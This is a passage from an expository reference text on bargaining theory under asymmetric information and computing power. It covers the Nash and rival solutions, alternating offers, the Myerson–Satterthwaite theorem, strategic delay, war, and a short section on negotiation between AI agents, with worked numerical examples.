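# Bargaining between agents with unequal information and computing power

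## The bargaining problem and its standard solutions

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle which agreement to make. A firm and a union bargain over wages, two states over a tariff, and a buyer and a seller over a price. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have worked on bargaining since the mid-twentieth century. Some state principles that a reasonable division should satisfy and work out which division satisfies them. Others specify a procedure of offers and replies and work out what self-interested parties would do in it.

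Most of this theory assumes that both parties know which agreements are possible and what each is worth to either side, and that both can do whatever calculation the choice requires. Real parties often differ in all these respects. A car dealer knows more about a car's history than the buyer does, and a bank can run a pricing model that its client cannot. Such differences may change how the parties divide the gain, and also which agreements they can reach at all. Telling these effects apart requires understanding the standard theory first.

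### Agreements, disagreement and utility

According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists long tended to think that the facts of an exchange did not fully determine its terms, and that a vague "bargaining ability" settled the rest. The mathematician John Nash broke with that view in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which reduced a negotiation to the set of possible agreements and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Either party can bring about disagreement alone, because an agreement needs the consent of both.

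Both objects consist of utilities. A utility function gives each outcome a number. A party prefers outcomes with higher numbers and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' numbers. All the rules below are illustrated with one example. A and B can divide 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it, and otherwise get nothing. A receives x dollars and has utility x. B receives the other 100 − x dollars and has utility equal to the square root of that amount. B therefore dislikes risk. A coin toss between nothing and 100 dollars has utility 5 for B, the same as 25 dollars for certain, while A values the same toss as much as 50 dollars for certain.

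The surplus, the total gain from an agreement over what the parties get without one, is 100 dollars. An agreement is individually rational if it leaves neither party worse off than disagreement, as every division of the money does here. An outcome is efficient if no change could make one party better off without making the other worse off. Any division that allocates all 100 dollars is efficient, so efficiency alone does not determine the split. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from the set of possible ones, given the disagreement point.

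### Nash's solution and its weighted form

Nash imposed four conditions, or axioms, on such a rule:

- The rule picks an efficient agreement.
- If the two parties' positions are exactly alike, they get equal utility (symmetry).
- A change in the units or the zero point of either party's utility makes no difference to the actual agreement (scale invariance).
- If the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they choose it again from any smaller set that still contains it (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

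Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of the two gains, (a − a0)(b − b0), where a and b are the parties' utilities and a0 and b0 are their utilities at the disagreement point. In the example both disagreement utilities are zero, so the rule maximizes x·√(100 − x). The maximum is at x = 200/3, so A gets about 66.7 dollars and B about 33.3.

B does worse because, at an equal split, moving one dollar from B to A raises A's utility by 2 percent and lowers B's by only about 1 percent, which increases the product. The product stops growing when A has 66.7 dollars, where the gain and the loss are both 1.5 percent. More generally, a party's Nash payoff rises when its opponent becomes more averse to risk, according to a theorem of Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler cited by Kıbrıs (2008) in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

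The example can illustrate the short proof that no other solution satisfies the axioms. Dividing A's utility by 66.7 and B's by 5.77, the square root of 33.3, moves the agreement with the largest product to (1, 1). Every other possible agreement must then lie on or below the line where the two utilities add up to 2. If one lay above it, the parties could mix that agreement with (1, 1) by a lottery and get a product above 1, but 1 is the largest product possible. The set of possible agreements therefore fits inside a larger symmetric region bounded by that line. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution for the larger region is (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is also the solution for the smaller set, and by scale invariance, the same agreement is the solution in the original units.

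Nash took the symmetry axiom to mean that the two bargainers have equal skill. Theorists who do not want to assume this drop the axiom, which leaves a family of weighted Nash solutions. Each maximises a^p · b^(1 − p) when disagreement gives zero, where p is A's weight and lies between 0 and 1. In the 100-dollar example, A gets 200p/(1 + p) dollars, which is 66.7 at p = 1/2, about 85.7 at p = 3/4, and 50 at p = 1/3. The weight is usually called bargaining power. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, calls it "clout" and justifies the word with a theorem by the economist Ehud Kalai. If A has clout 2 and B has clout 1, the result matches an ordinary three-person Nash problem with two copies of A. The weight is an input to the formula, so its source has to be explained separately.

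### Two rival rules

Independence is the most criticized of the four axioms. Suppose a regulation forbids A to take more than 66.7 of the 100 dollars. The Nash solution does not change, although the limit rules out every agreement that A would prefer to it. Many people would expect the limit to weaken A's claim.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, replaced independence with individual monotonicity, and again found a unique solution. Individual monotonicity requires that a party not end up with less when new agreements become possible and the most the other party could hope for stays the same. The resulting rule gives each party the same fraction of its best case, which is the most it could gain from any individually rational agreement. A's best case is a utility of 100 and B's is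 10, so x/100 = √(100 − x)/10, which gives A about 61.8 dollars and B about 38.2. Under the regulation that caps A's share, A's best case falls to 66.7, and the rule cuts A's share to about 48 dollars.

Under Nash's rule, a party can lose when the set of possible agreements grows. Suppose the possible utility pairs are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3/4, 3/4), with all mixtures of these and anything worse. Nash's rule picks (3/4, 3/4). If a further agreement worth (1, 0.7) is then discovered, the second party can get at least as much as before for every level of the first party's utility. But Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.7), so the second party's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead raises both parties from 0.75 to about 0.77. The difference matters when one party is better at discovering agreements, because under Nash's rule the other may have reason to wish the discovery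 had not happened.

The egalitarian solution, also due to Kalai, gives both parties the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. Under this rule, neither party loses when the set of agreements grows, even if the parties' best cases change. But the rule is not scale invariant. In the 100-dollar example, it requires x = √(100 − x), so A gets 9.5 dollars and B gets 90.5. Multiplying B's utility by ten doesn't change B's preferences or which gambles B would take, but the condition becomes x = 10·√(100 − x) and A gets 61.8 dollars. If A's utility is instead counted in cents and B's is left as it was, A gets about ten cents.

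| Rule | A's dollars | B's dollars | A's dollars if B's utility is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 | 61.8 |
| Egalitarian | 9.5 | 90.5 | 61.8 |

The egalitarian rule therefore makes sense only where the two parties' utilities are comparable, meaning that a unit for one counts as much as a unit for the other. Kıbrıs treats this as an extra assumption about how to interpret the utility numbers. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, goes further and finds the rule hard to justify as an account of behaviour. The choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules is also unsettled, and parties who insist on different rules can fail to reach any agreement. The same can happen with programs that commit after reading each other's code.

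### Alternating offers

None of these rules describes how A and B reach their agreement. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) proposed a second approach, which models the negotiation itself as a game in which each party acts for itself. The best-known model of this kind is Ariel Rubinstein's (1982), in which two players divide a cake of size 1. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses it. After a refusal, player 2 makes a proposal in the next round, and the players keep alternating without limit. Each player has a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it arrives one round later, so a higher factor means more patience. The players' factors are d1 and d2, and utility equals the share of the cake.

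An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This condition rules out almost nothing in this game, because any division can be an equilibrium if both players always insist on it. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, explains that most of these equilibria rely on threats that are not credible. A player who expects half the cake next round and has a discount factor of 0.8 values that prospect at 0.4 today, so a threat to turn down 0.45 is not credible. Rubinstein therefore required a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players would want to carry out every threat when the time came.

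Let v1 be the share that player 1 gets when it is player 1's turn to propose, and v2 the share that player 2 gets when it is player 2's turn. If player 2 refuses an offer, it can get v2 one round later, which is worth d2·v2 now. Player 1 has to offer that much and need not offer more:

v1 = 1 − d2·v2

By the same reasoning in the other direction, v2 = 1 − d1·v1. Put the second equation into the first and solve:

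v1 = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

For d1 = 0.9 and d2 = 0.8 this is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, and player 2 accepts the remaining 0.29 at once. If player 2 had opened, player 1 would have received about 0.64, so moving first gives player 1 about 0.07 more of the cake. Ray shows that no other subgame-perfect outcome exists by applying the same argument to the lowest and highest shares that a proposer could get in any such equilibrium. Both equal the formula.

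If a later payoff is worth nothing to the responder, d2 = 0 and the proposer takes the whole cake. This extreme case of the formula is the take-it-or-leave-it offer, a single final offer that the responder can only accept or reject.

The first-mover advantage depends on how long a refusal delays the next offer. As the time between offers shrinks, with each player's impatience per unit of time held fixed, player 1's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2), where r1 and r2 are the discount rates, the negative logarithms of d1 and d2. For factors of 0.9 and 0.8 the limit is about 0.68, whoever makes the first offer. Vartiainen proves more generally that the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution in which each party's weight is proportional to −1/log d, or 1/r. Patience is therefore one source of the bargaining power that the axioms left unexplained. With these discount factors, A's weight in the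 100-dollar example would be 0.68 and A would get about 81 dollars.

Such weights need careful interpretation. If B's utility is the square root of its money and B discounts that utility at 0.8 per round, B ranks dated sums of money exactly as it would if its utility were the money itself and its discount factor were 0.64. Within this model, calling B risk-averse or merely impatient is a matter of notation, and Binmore and colleagues warn against pushing the interpretation too far. The risk that talks collapse can also press parties to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies a version in which the parties do not mind waiting but every refusal carries some such risk. As that risk becomes negligible, the outcome approaches the Nash solution with equal weights.

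Details of the procedure can matter a great deal. If delay costs each player a fixed amount per round instead of a fraction of the cake, an opening player whose cost is even slightly lower takes everything. The effect of an outside option also depends on the procedure. Suppose that two equally patient, risk-neutral parties alternate offers in quick succession, so that they split 100 dollars evenly, and that one of them can leave for a deal worth 30 dollars elsewhere. Nash's formula gives that party 65 dollars if the 30 is used as its disagreement utility. In the alternating-offers game the option changes nothing, because the party already expects 50 and would never leave for 30. An option worth 60 would get it exactly 60. Anyone who applies Nash's formula therefore has to decide whether disagreement would mean delay, a collapse of the talks, or one party leaving for another deal.

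### Missing facts and missing computation

Nash began with the idealised assumptions that the two individuals are highly rational, can each accurately compare their own desires, have equal bargaining skill, and fully know each other's tastes. Weights relax the assumption of equal skill. Every calculation above still relies on the other assumptions, which can fail in two different ways.

One party may lack facts that the other has. Economists call a party's private information, such as its true valuation of a good, its type. Suppose that only B knows how B values money, and that an arbitrator applies Nash's rule to whatever the parties report. If B tells the truth, it gets 33.3 dollars. If B claims to value money just as A does, the arbitrator sees a symmetric problem and awards 50 dollars to each, so B gains 16.7 dollars by lying. Kıbrıs works through a similar game in which the European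 Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff, and both sides do best by pretending to be indifferent to risk. A rule is incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting its type, so Nash's rule is not incentive compatible. Changing the rule may not fully solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, in many cases no rule secures every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

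A party may instead have all the facts and be unable to work out what follows from them. *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (Benthall and Chuang, 2012) isolates this case with a very simple game. Fair coin tosses produce a string of zeros and ones of random length. Two players each choose, in advance, a program that will take the string and output a number. A player whose program correctly counts the ones wins a prize, which the players share if both programs are right. The only difference between the players is that the first player's program must finish within a fixed number of steps, however long the string is, while the second player's program may take time proportional to the length.

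The second player counts and is always right, while the first player has to guess. If the first player knew only that the string had 100 digits, the best guess would be 50, which would be right a little less than 8 percent of the time. The expected shares of the prize would then be about 4 percent and 96 percent, even though nobody has hidden any information.

Benthall and Chuang call the difference computational asymmetry, by analogy with asymmetric information. From here on, the term means a difference in what parties can work out from the same facts, because of time, memory, attention or the cost of computing. Extra computing power helps only up to what the task requires. If both players in the counting game could count, a faster machine would gain its owner nothing. Benthall and Chuang regard that game as the trivial case, since the weaker program cannot read all of its input. In their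 second game both programs can read the whole payoff table of a contest, but only one has time to compute an equilibrium strategy for it. That player can guarantee itself a positive expected gain, though they do not show how large. They also concede that the limits on the players are contrived and that abstract classes of running time may be a poor model of real limits on computing. Neither game involves bargaining, so the games support the distinction but give little evidence of how much money it shifts in a negotiation.

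The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A party that lacks a fact can ask for it, and the difficulty is getting an honest answer. The weaker player in the counting game already has the string, so a second copy would not help. It needs more time, a quick way to check someone else's count, or a reason to trust the player who did the counting.

### Why a smaller weight is not enough

Giving a lower bargaining weight p to the party that knows or computes less can account for some differences between the parties, but not all. It works if the weaker party is only slower to reply or pays more for each round of talks, because these differences change how the parties split the gains but not which agreements are possible.

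But the set itself can also change. Suppose A and B both value money at face value. They can divide 100 dollars under a one-line contract, or take on a joint project that would bring 150 dollars under a contract of several hundred interlocking clauses. A can work out what each version of the long contract would pay, but B cannot do so before the deadline, so B cannot tell a version that pays it 30 dollars from one that costs it 30. In principle the parties can reach any division of the 150 dollars, and a weighted Nash solution with p = 0.8 gives A 120 and B 30. B will not sign, though it might if it had some reason to trust that A had not offered the losing version. They therefore use the one-line contract, and the same weight gives A 80 and B 20.

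No weight in the original problem could have produced that result, because every weighted Nash solution is efficient. On the larger set, the two shares would add up to 150 dollars, but 80 and 20 add up to only 100. B's weakness cost A 40 dollars and B 10. Because the asymmetry can change the set of possible agreements, one has to know which agreements remain before using a weight to choose among them.

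The standard theory does not settle which agreements are feasible. Theorists generally call an agreement feasible if it is physically available, and Binmore and colleagues explicitly exclude from their subject the question of how bargainers determine what is jointly feasible. The cases that follow need a stricter sense, so this reference uses its own working definition, under which an agreement is feasible if the parties can find and judge it, both accept it given what each privately knows, and can rely on each other or on some outside mechanism to carry it out.

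Even in Nash's own example, in which Bill and Jack barter nine objects, finding a good agreement takes some search. The objects can be distributed in 512 ways, and each further object doubles that number. In the best distribution by Nash's rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, and the gains are 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack. A party that cannot run such a search may never learn that a good agreement exists. However, Vazirani notes that a computer that can quickly check whether a given pair of utilities is possible can also approximate the Nash solution as closely as one likes in reasonable time.

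Judging a proposed agreement means working out what it is worth to oneself. B could not do this with the long contract, even after A had found and proposed it. Hidden types matter when the parties decide whether to accept. If B privately has another offer worth 40 dollars, B will refuse the 33.3 dollars that Nash's rule awards it, however fair the split looks to A, who does not know of the offer. An agreement that both have found, judged and accepted can still fail when it is carried out. If the 100 dollars arrive in A's account and B has only A's promise, B has to consider what would make A pay.

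Whether an agreement passes depends on the parties and the deadline as well as its terms. With another week and a competent accountant, B could judge the long contract, and the 150 dollars would become attainable without any change to the contract's terms.

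## A seller and a buyer who hide their values

Extra time or expertise does little to help a party that lacks a fact the other side has reason to hide. In the standard example, a single sale, a good is worth c to its seller and v to a buyer. Both values are drawn independently and uniformly from the range between 0 and 1. The seller knows only c and the buyer knows only v, but each knows the distribution of the other's value. Both care only about their average gain in money.

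A trade creates a surplus of v − c, so it is worthwhile whenever v exceeds c. This happens half the time, and the surplus then averages 1/3. Across all pairs, counting those with nothing to gain as zero, the buyer and seller can together gain at most 1/6 on average.

### Why each side shades its offer

Suppose first that the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at price p. The buyer accepts if v is at least p, which has probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected profit is (p − c)(1 − p). She would gain nothing from a price equal to her cost c. A higher price makes a sale less likely but more profitable, and her expected profit is largest at p = (1 + c)/2. A seller with a cost of 0.2 therefore asks 0.6. A buyer with a value of 0.5 refuses, although any price between 0.2 and 0.5 would have left both better off.

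Over all costs and values, this procedure leads to a trade a quarter of the time, and the total gain averages 1/8, of which the seller gets 1/12 and the buyer 1/24. The buyer keeps a third of the total gain because the seller doesn't know how much she can safely demand. With full information, whoever makes a final offer takes the whole surplus.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure, now usually called a double auction, that treats the buyer and seller alike. Each submits a sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the good.

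Honest offers are not an equilibrium of this game. If the seller always asks exactly c, a buyer with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.8 gains 0.16 on average. If he bids 0.53, he misses the trades in which c lies between 0.53 and 0.8, but he pays less in all the others, and his average gain rises to 0.21. The seller has the same kind of reason to ask for more than her cost. Each side's shading then changes the other's best offer, and the two adjustments are consistent when

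seller's asking price = 2c/3 + 1/4

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

Given the seller's formula, her asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises his bid b a little, he makes a few more trades, each worth v − b to him, but he also pays half of the increase in every trade he would have made anyway. The two effects cancel when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives the buyer's formula above.

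Buyers with the highest values shade their bids the most. A buyer with a value of 1 bids 3/4, while a buyer with a value of 1/4 bids exactly 1/4 and has no real chance of trading. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the parties trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. With c = 0.2 and v = 0.8, the offers are about 0.38 and 0.62, and they trade at 0.5. With c = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the seller asks about 0.52 and the buyer bids about 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 0.2.

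Trade therefore occurs with probability 9/32 instead of 1/2, so the parties miss nearly 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, the ones with the least to gain. Their total gain averages 9/64, about 84 percent of the 1/6 they would average if they made every worthwhile trade. The game also has worse equilibria. In one, the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, so they never trade, and neither can gain by deviating alone.

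### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Another procedure might seem able to recover the missing trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can, whatever its rules. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over one indivisible good.
- Each knows its own valuation, and the two valuations are statistically independent.
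- Each valuation can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, and money is worth the same to them with or without the good.
- Either party can stay out if, knowing its own valuation, it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no incentive compatible and individually rational rule brings about a trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure at once. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both parties for their valuations in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. Anyone who gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which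 is impossible in equilibrium. So it is enough to study rules under which both parties report honestly. The honest version of the double auction, for example, orders a trade when v is at least c + 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 1/2)/3.

The example above shows why no rule succeeds. Suppose some rule secured every worthwhile trade and made honesty optimal. A buyer with value v would then get the good whenever c is below v, which has probability v. A buyer with value 0.60 could pretend that his value is 0.59. He would then get the good with probability 0.59 and pay the same on average as a buyer whose value is 0.59, but the good would be worth 0.01 more to him. To keep him honest, the rule must let him gain at least 0.59 × 0.01 more than that buyer. Adding up such steps from 0 to v gives v²/2. A buyer with value 0 can't be made to lose, because he can stay away, so a buyer with value v must gain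 at least v²/2. Averaged over v, this minimum gain is 1/6.

By the same argument, a seller with cost c must gain at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The buyer and seller must therefore gain a total of 1/3 on average if both are to report their values honestly. All the worthwhile trades together create an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider has to supply the other 1/6.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes a scheme that needs exactly this subsidy. The two parties trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither party's report affects its own price, so neither can gain by lying. But each party then gains the full v − c, so the scheme loses v − c on every trade. An entrance fee could cover the loss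 only if everyone would pay it, and a buyer with a value near 0 would not.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also found that no voluntary, unsubsidized procedure gives a larger expected total gain in this example than the double auction's 9/64. They aimed for the largest total gain, and Myerson later developed a separate criterion for choosing a fair rule. A broker who controls the trade and wants a profit takes money out of the trade instead of subsidizing it. The broker's most profitable rule allows a trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2, which cuts the probability of trade to 1/8.

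The proof doesn't limit what the parties can compute. Both already choose exact best replies, so a faster machine would only find the same shaded offers sooner. Computing power could help them design a better procedure. Fixing the price at 1/2 and letting either party refuse yields a total of 1/8, and switching to the double auction raises that by an eighth, to 9/64. They can't exceed 9/64 without changing what they know or some other condition of the theorem.

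Computation could change what they know if other data, such as the buyer's past purchases, contained information about v. A seller who could predict v perfectly would ask for exactly v whenever it exceeded her cost. Every worthwhile trade would then happen, and the seller would take the whole average gain of 1/6. The buyer's average gain would fall to zero, from 1/24 when the seller makes a final offer without knowing v.

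### Conditions under which efficient trade returns

The theorem holds only when it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile. If costs lie between 0 and 0.4 and values between 0.6 and 1, a fixed price of 0.5 suits everyone, so every worthwhile trade happens. Worthwhile trades can still fail if the parties don't use such a rule. Suppose everyone knows that the seller's cost is 0 and that the buyer's value lies between 0.2 and 1. A price of 0.2 would always produce a trade, but the seller's most profitable final offer is 0.5, which the buyer refuses three times in eight.

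Gaps within the ranges can also make efficient trade possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile trade is between the low-cost seller and the high-value buyer, and both would accept a fixed price of 2. If every number between these extremes has even a small positive density, the impossibility result applies again.

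Efficient trade may also be possible when the two valuations are not independent, a result that Ausubel and colleagues credit to McAfee and Reny, among others. If high costs tend to go with high values, a buyer's own value is evidence about the seller's cost. A mediator can then add a side bet on the seller's report, at odds that break even for a buyer who has reported honestly and lose money for one who has not. When the correlation is weak, the bets have to be very large. The method therefore relies on parties who don't mind risk and can afford to lose, and on a mediator who knows the correlation accurately, conditions that few actual sales meet.

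The split of ownership also matters. Suppose two partners own shares r and 1 − r of a firm, and each privately values the whole firm at some number between 0 and 1, as before. Efficiency requires the partner with the higher value to buy out the other. A partner with value v and share r ends up with the whole firm with probability v, so its holding changes by v − r on average. The argument about small lies now gives a required gain of (v − r)²/2, which is zero when v = r. That partner's expected purchases equal its expected sales, so it has no reason to exaggerate in either direction.

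With equal shares, the two partners together need 1/12 on average, and the buyout creates 1/6. If one partner's share is r, they need r² − r + 1/3, which is at most 1/6 as long as neither share exceeds about 0.789. Ausubel and colleagues report this limit from work by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer. When r = 1, one party owns everything, so the problem is the original sale and the requirement is again 1/3.

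Having the seller and the buyer sign up before they learn their valuations can also remove the obstacle. Each can then pay an entrance fee of 1/12 to finance the 1/6 subsidy and still expect to gain 1/12. A buyer who already knows that his value is below about 0.41 would refuse to pay. Competition reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Ausubel and colleagues note that with m sellers and m buyers, each trader's misreport shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m and the loss in proportion to 1/m², so doubling the number of traders on both sides cuts the loss to about a quarter.

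Efficient trade is also possible when the parties know each other's valuations and are uncertain only about the other's patience, because they can trade at once at any price between the valuations. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that money is worth the same with or without the good. They assume instead that people want the good more as they get richer, and show that efficient trade is possible if private information does not affect utility too strongly.

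### Delay as a costly signal

The double auction also requires both parties to commit to walking away if their offers fail, which real bargainers may be unable to do. With c = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the two failed offers reveal both valuations to anyone who knows the formulas. The parties then know that they have a surplus of 0.2 to divide, but the rules don't allow them to trade. Offers fail despite a positive surplus in 7 of every 32 pairings. The parties would be tempted to reopen the talks, and if they expected to do so, they would make different initial offers.

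If talks can continue, waiting can prove a party's type. Any seller can claim a high cost, but delay shrinks each payoff by the same fraction, so a party with more to gain loses more by waiting. Suppose a seller can get a price of 0.5 now or 0.6 later, and later payoffs keep 70 percent of their value. If her cost is 0.1, she gains 0.4 by selling now and 0.35 by waiting, so she sells at once. If her cost is 0.4, she gains 0.1 by selling now and 0.14 by waiting, so she waits. A buyer who sees her wait has good reason to believe that her cost is high.

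Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, found equilibria of this kind in which delay persists even when offers can follow each other almost instantly. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extended their analysis to the case where both sides have private valuations. In his equilibrium, neither party makes an offer at first. As time passes, each becomes more pessimistic, because a partner with a lot to gain would already have made one. Eventually the party that expects to gain more makes an offer, and the timing reveals its valuation. The other party either accepts or waits long enough to prove its own valuation, then makes a counter-offer that the first accepts.

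When c = 0.1, v = 0.4 and offers can follow each other almost instantly, the seller stays silent until payoffs have shrunk to 74 percent of their original value, then asks for 0.4. The buyer waits until payoffs have halved from there, to 37 percent, and offers 0.25, the midpoint of the two valuations. The seller accepts, and they split the surplus evenly, but discounting has reduced it from 0.3 to about 0.11.

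In this equilibrium every worthwhile trade eventually happens, and the total gain is still lower than in the double auction:

| Procedure | Probability of trade | Average total gain | Share of the possible 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule with an outside subsidy | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Double auction | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Seller's final offer | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
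| Offers with strategic delay | 1/2 | 3/32 | 56% |

The loss is uneven. Cramton calculates that sellers with costs above 0.57, who rarely trade in the double auction, do better with delay. He also stresses that his equilibrium is one of a continuum, so the 56 percent is an example of the loss signalling can cause, not a prediction of how real talks will go.

### War and AI agents

War presents a similar puzzle, since it destroys things that both sides could have divided. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that under broad conditions some peaceful settlement exists that both states would prefer to fighting. He gave two explanations for why rational states still go to war. One is that they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is that they may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement.

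Private information can lead to war. In a simple example, states A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each, and A would win a war for all of it with probability 0.6. Whoever wins, fighting would cause B losses of 0.1 and A losses of either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal probability, and only A knows which. A will therefore fight rather than accept less than 0.55 if its losses would be low, or less than 0.25 if they would be high. If B can make one final offer, it can guarantee peace by giving A 0.55 and keeping 0.45. If B offers 0.25 instead, it keeps 0.75 half the time and otherwise fights a war worth 0.3 to it, for an average of 0.525. B therefore makes the lower offer and accepts an even chance of war. A could not change this by announcing that its losses would be low, because it would say so in either case.

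B is in the same position as the seller who asks 0.6 for a good that costs her 0.2. But the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to this example, because both states know that a settlement giving A 0.6 of the territory would avoid war whatever A's costs. B's wish for a better deal, together with its power to make a final offer, contributes as much to the war as A's secrecy about its costs.

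Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply both lines of work to AI agents that negotiate with each other. An agent may not know how much its counterpart values an agreement, what alternatives it has, or what it believes. Demanding more then carries a greater risk of refusal, and two agents that both weigh this risk correctly can still make incompatible demands. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not solve the problem by default, because it comes from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability.

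Their case rests on theory about rational parties in general, not on bargaining experiments with AI agents. It is sound for a one-off sale that meets the theorem's conditions. How much it matters in practice depends on how often those conditions hold, and AI agents may be able to change some of them. Hammond and colleagues note that agents written in code might disclose private information on condition that it will not be used against them. They also suggest that more capable agents might overcome the computational limits that have so far kept many truthful mechanisms out of practical use. In the sale above, such a mechanism could raise the expected gains from trade to 9/64, but reaching the full 1/6 would still require a subsidy or a change in what the parties know about each other.

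## A shared road and the choice of a fair rule under private information

The need for honest reports rules out some agreements, but it usually leaves several possible, and the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) extended Nash's solution to this choice. In one of its examples, two players may build a road together. Salamanca's *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information* (2018) builds on that example but replaces the road with an unspecified work project. The payoffs and probabilities below are Salamanca's.

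The road costs 10 dollars and is worth 10 to A. It is worth 10 to B with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Only B knows which, so B has a high type and a low type. A and B can split the cost in any way, and neither gains anything without an agreement. Both care only about their average gain in money.

A would break even by paying for the road alone, so A's gain equals B's contribution. The surplus is 10 if B is the high type and 5 if B is the low type, so the road is always worth building. If A knew B's type, Nash's solution would split the surplus equally. The high type would pay 5 and the low type 2.50, and A would gain 4.75 on average.

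### Bargaining over rules

When only B knows its type, the high type would claim to be low, pay 2.50 and gain 7.50 instead of 5. A and B therefore have to bargain over a rule that covers every report B might make. For each report, the rule fixes a probability q that they build and an expected contribution x from B. Incentive compatibility then requires:

high type: 10qH − xH ≥ 10qL − xL

low type: 5qL − xL ≥ 5qH − xH

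Suppose A and B always build the road, so that both probabilities are 1. The two conditions then imply that xH and xL are equal. The low type will not pay more than 5, so A can gain at most 5. A can do better only if B risks losing the road by claiming to be low. At the extreme, A demands 10 and accepts no less. The high type pays, since we assume throughout that an indifferent party accepts. The low type refuses, and A gains 9 on average. If B could not lie, A could collect 10 from the high type and 5 from the low type, an average of 9.50.

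The same conditions limit what all three can gain under any incentive compatible rule:

A's gain + 0.8 × high type's gain + 0.2 × low type's gain ≤ 9

The left side equals 8qH + qL + 0.1(xH − xL). The high type's honesty condition requires xH − xL to be at most 10qH − 10qL, so the whole expression is at most 9qH, which cannot exceed 9.

### Efficiency before, during and after the talks

Two rules that give A the same average gain show why the timing of an efficiency judgment matters. Under the flat rule, the agents always build the road and B always pays 4.50. A gains 4.50, B's high type gains 5.50 and B's low type gains 0.50. Under the coin-toss rule, the winner of the toss makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If B wins, B demands that A pay for everything. If A wins, A demands 10 from B, and the low type refuses. On average, A again gains 4.50, the high type gains 5 and the low type gains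 2.50.

*Ex post* efficiency is judged once everyone knows all the types. The coin-toss rule fails this test because a worthwhile road goes unbuilt when B is the low type and A wins the toss, which happens 5 percent of the time. The flat rule passes. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out *ex post* efficiency here, since everyone knows that the road is worth building.

*Ex ante* efficiency compares average gains before B learns its type. The coin-toss rule fails this test too, because B averages 4.75 under it and 5 under the flat rule, while A is no worse off under the flat rule. If A and B had bargained at that stage, Nash's ordinary solution would have made B always pay 4.75, giving each an average gain of 4.75.

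*Interim* efficiency is judged from the point of view of parties who know only their own types. The high type now prefers the flat rule, and the low type prefers the coin toss. Both rules reach the limit of 9, so no incentive compatible rule is better for A and both types of B. Salamanca, adapting a definition by Holmström and Myerson, calls such rules interim incentive efficient. This is the relevant standard for the road problem because B already knows its type when the talks begin.

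### The Nash product with types

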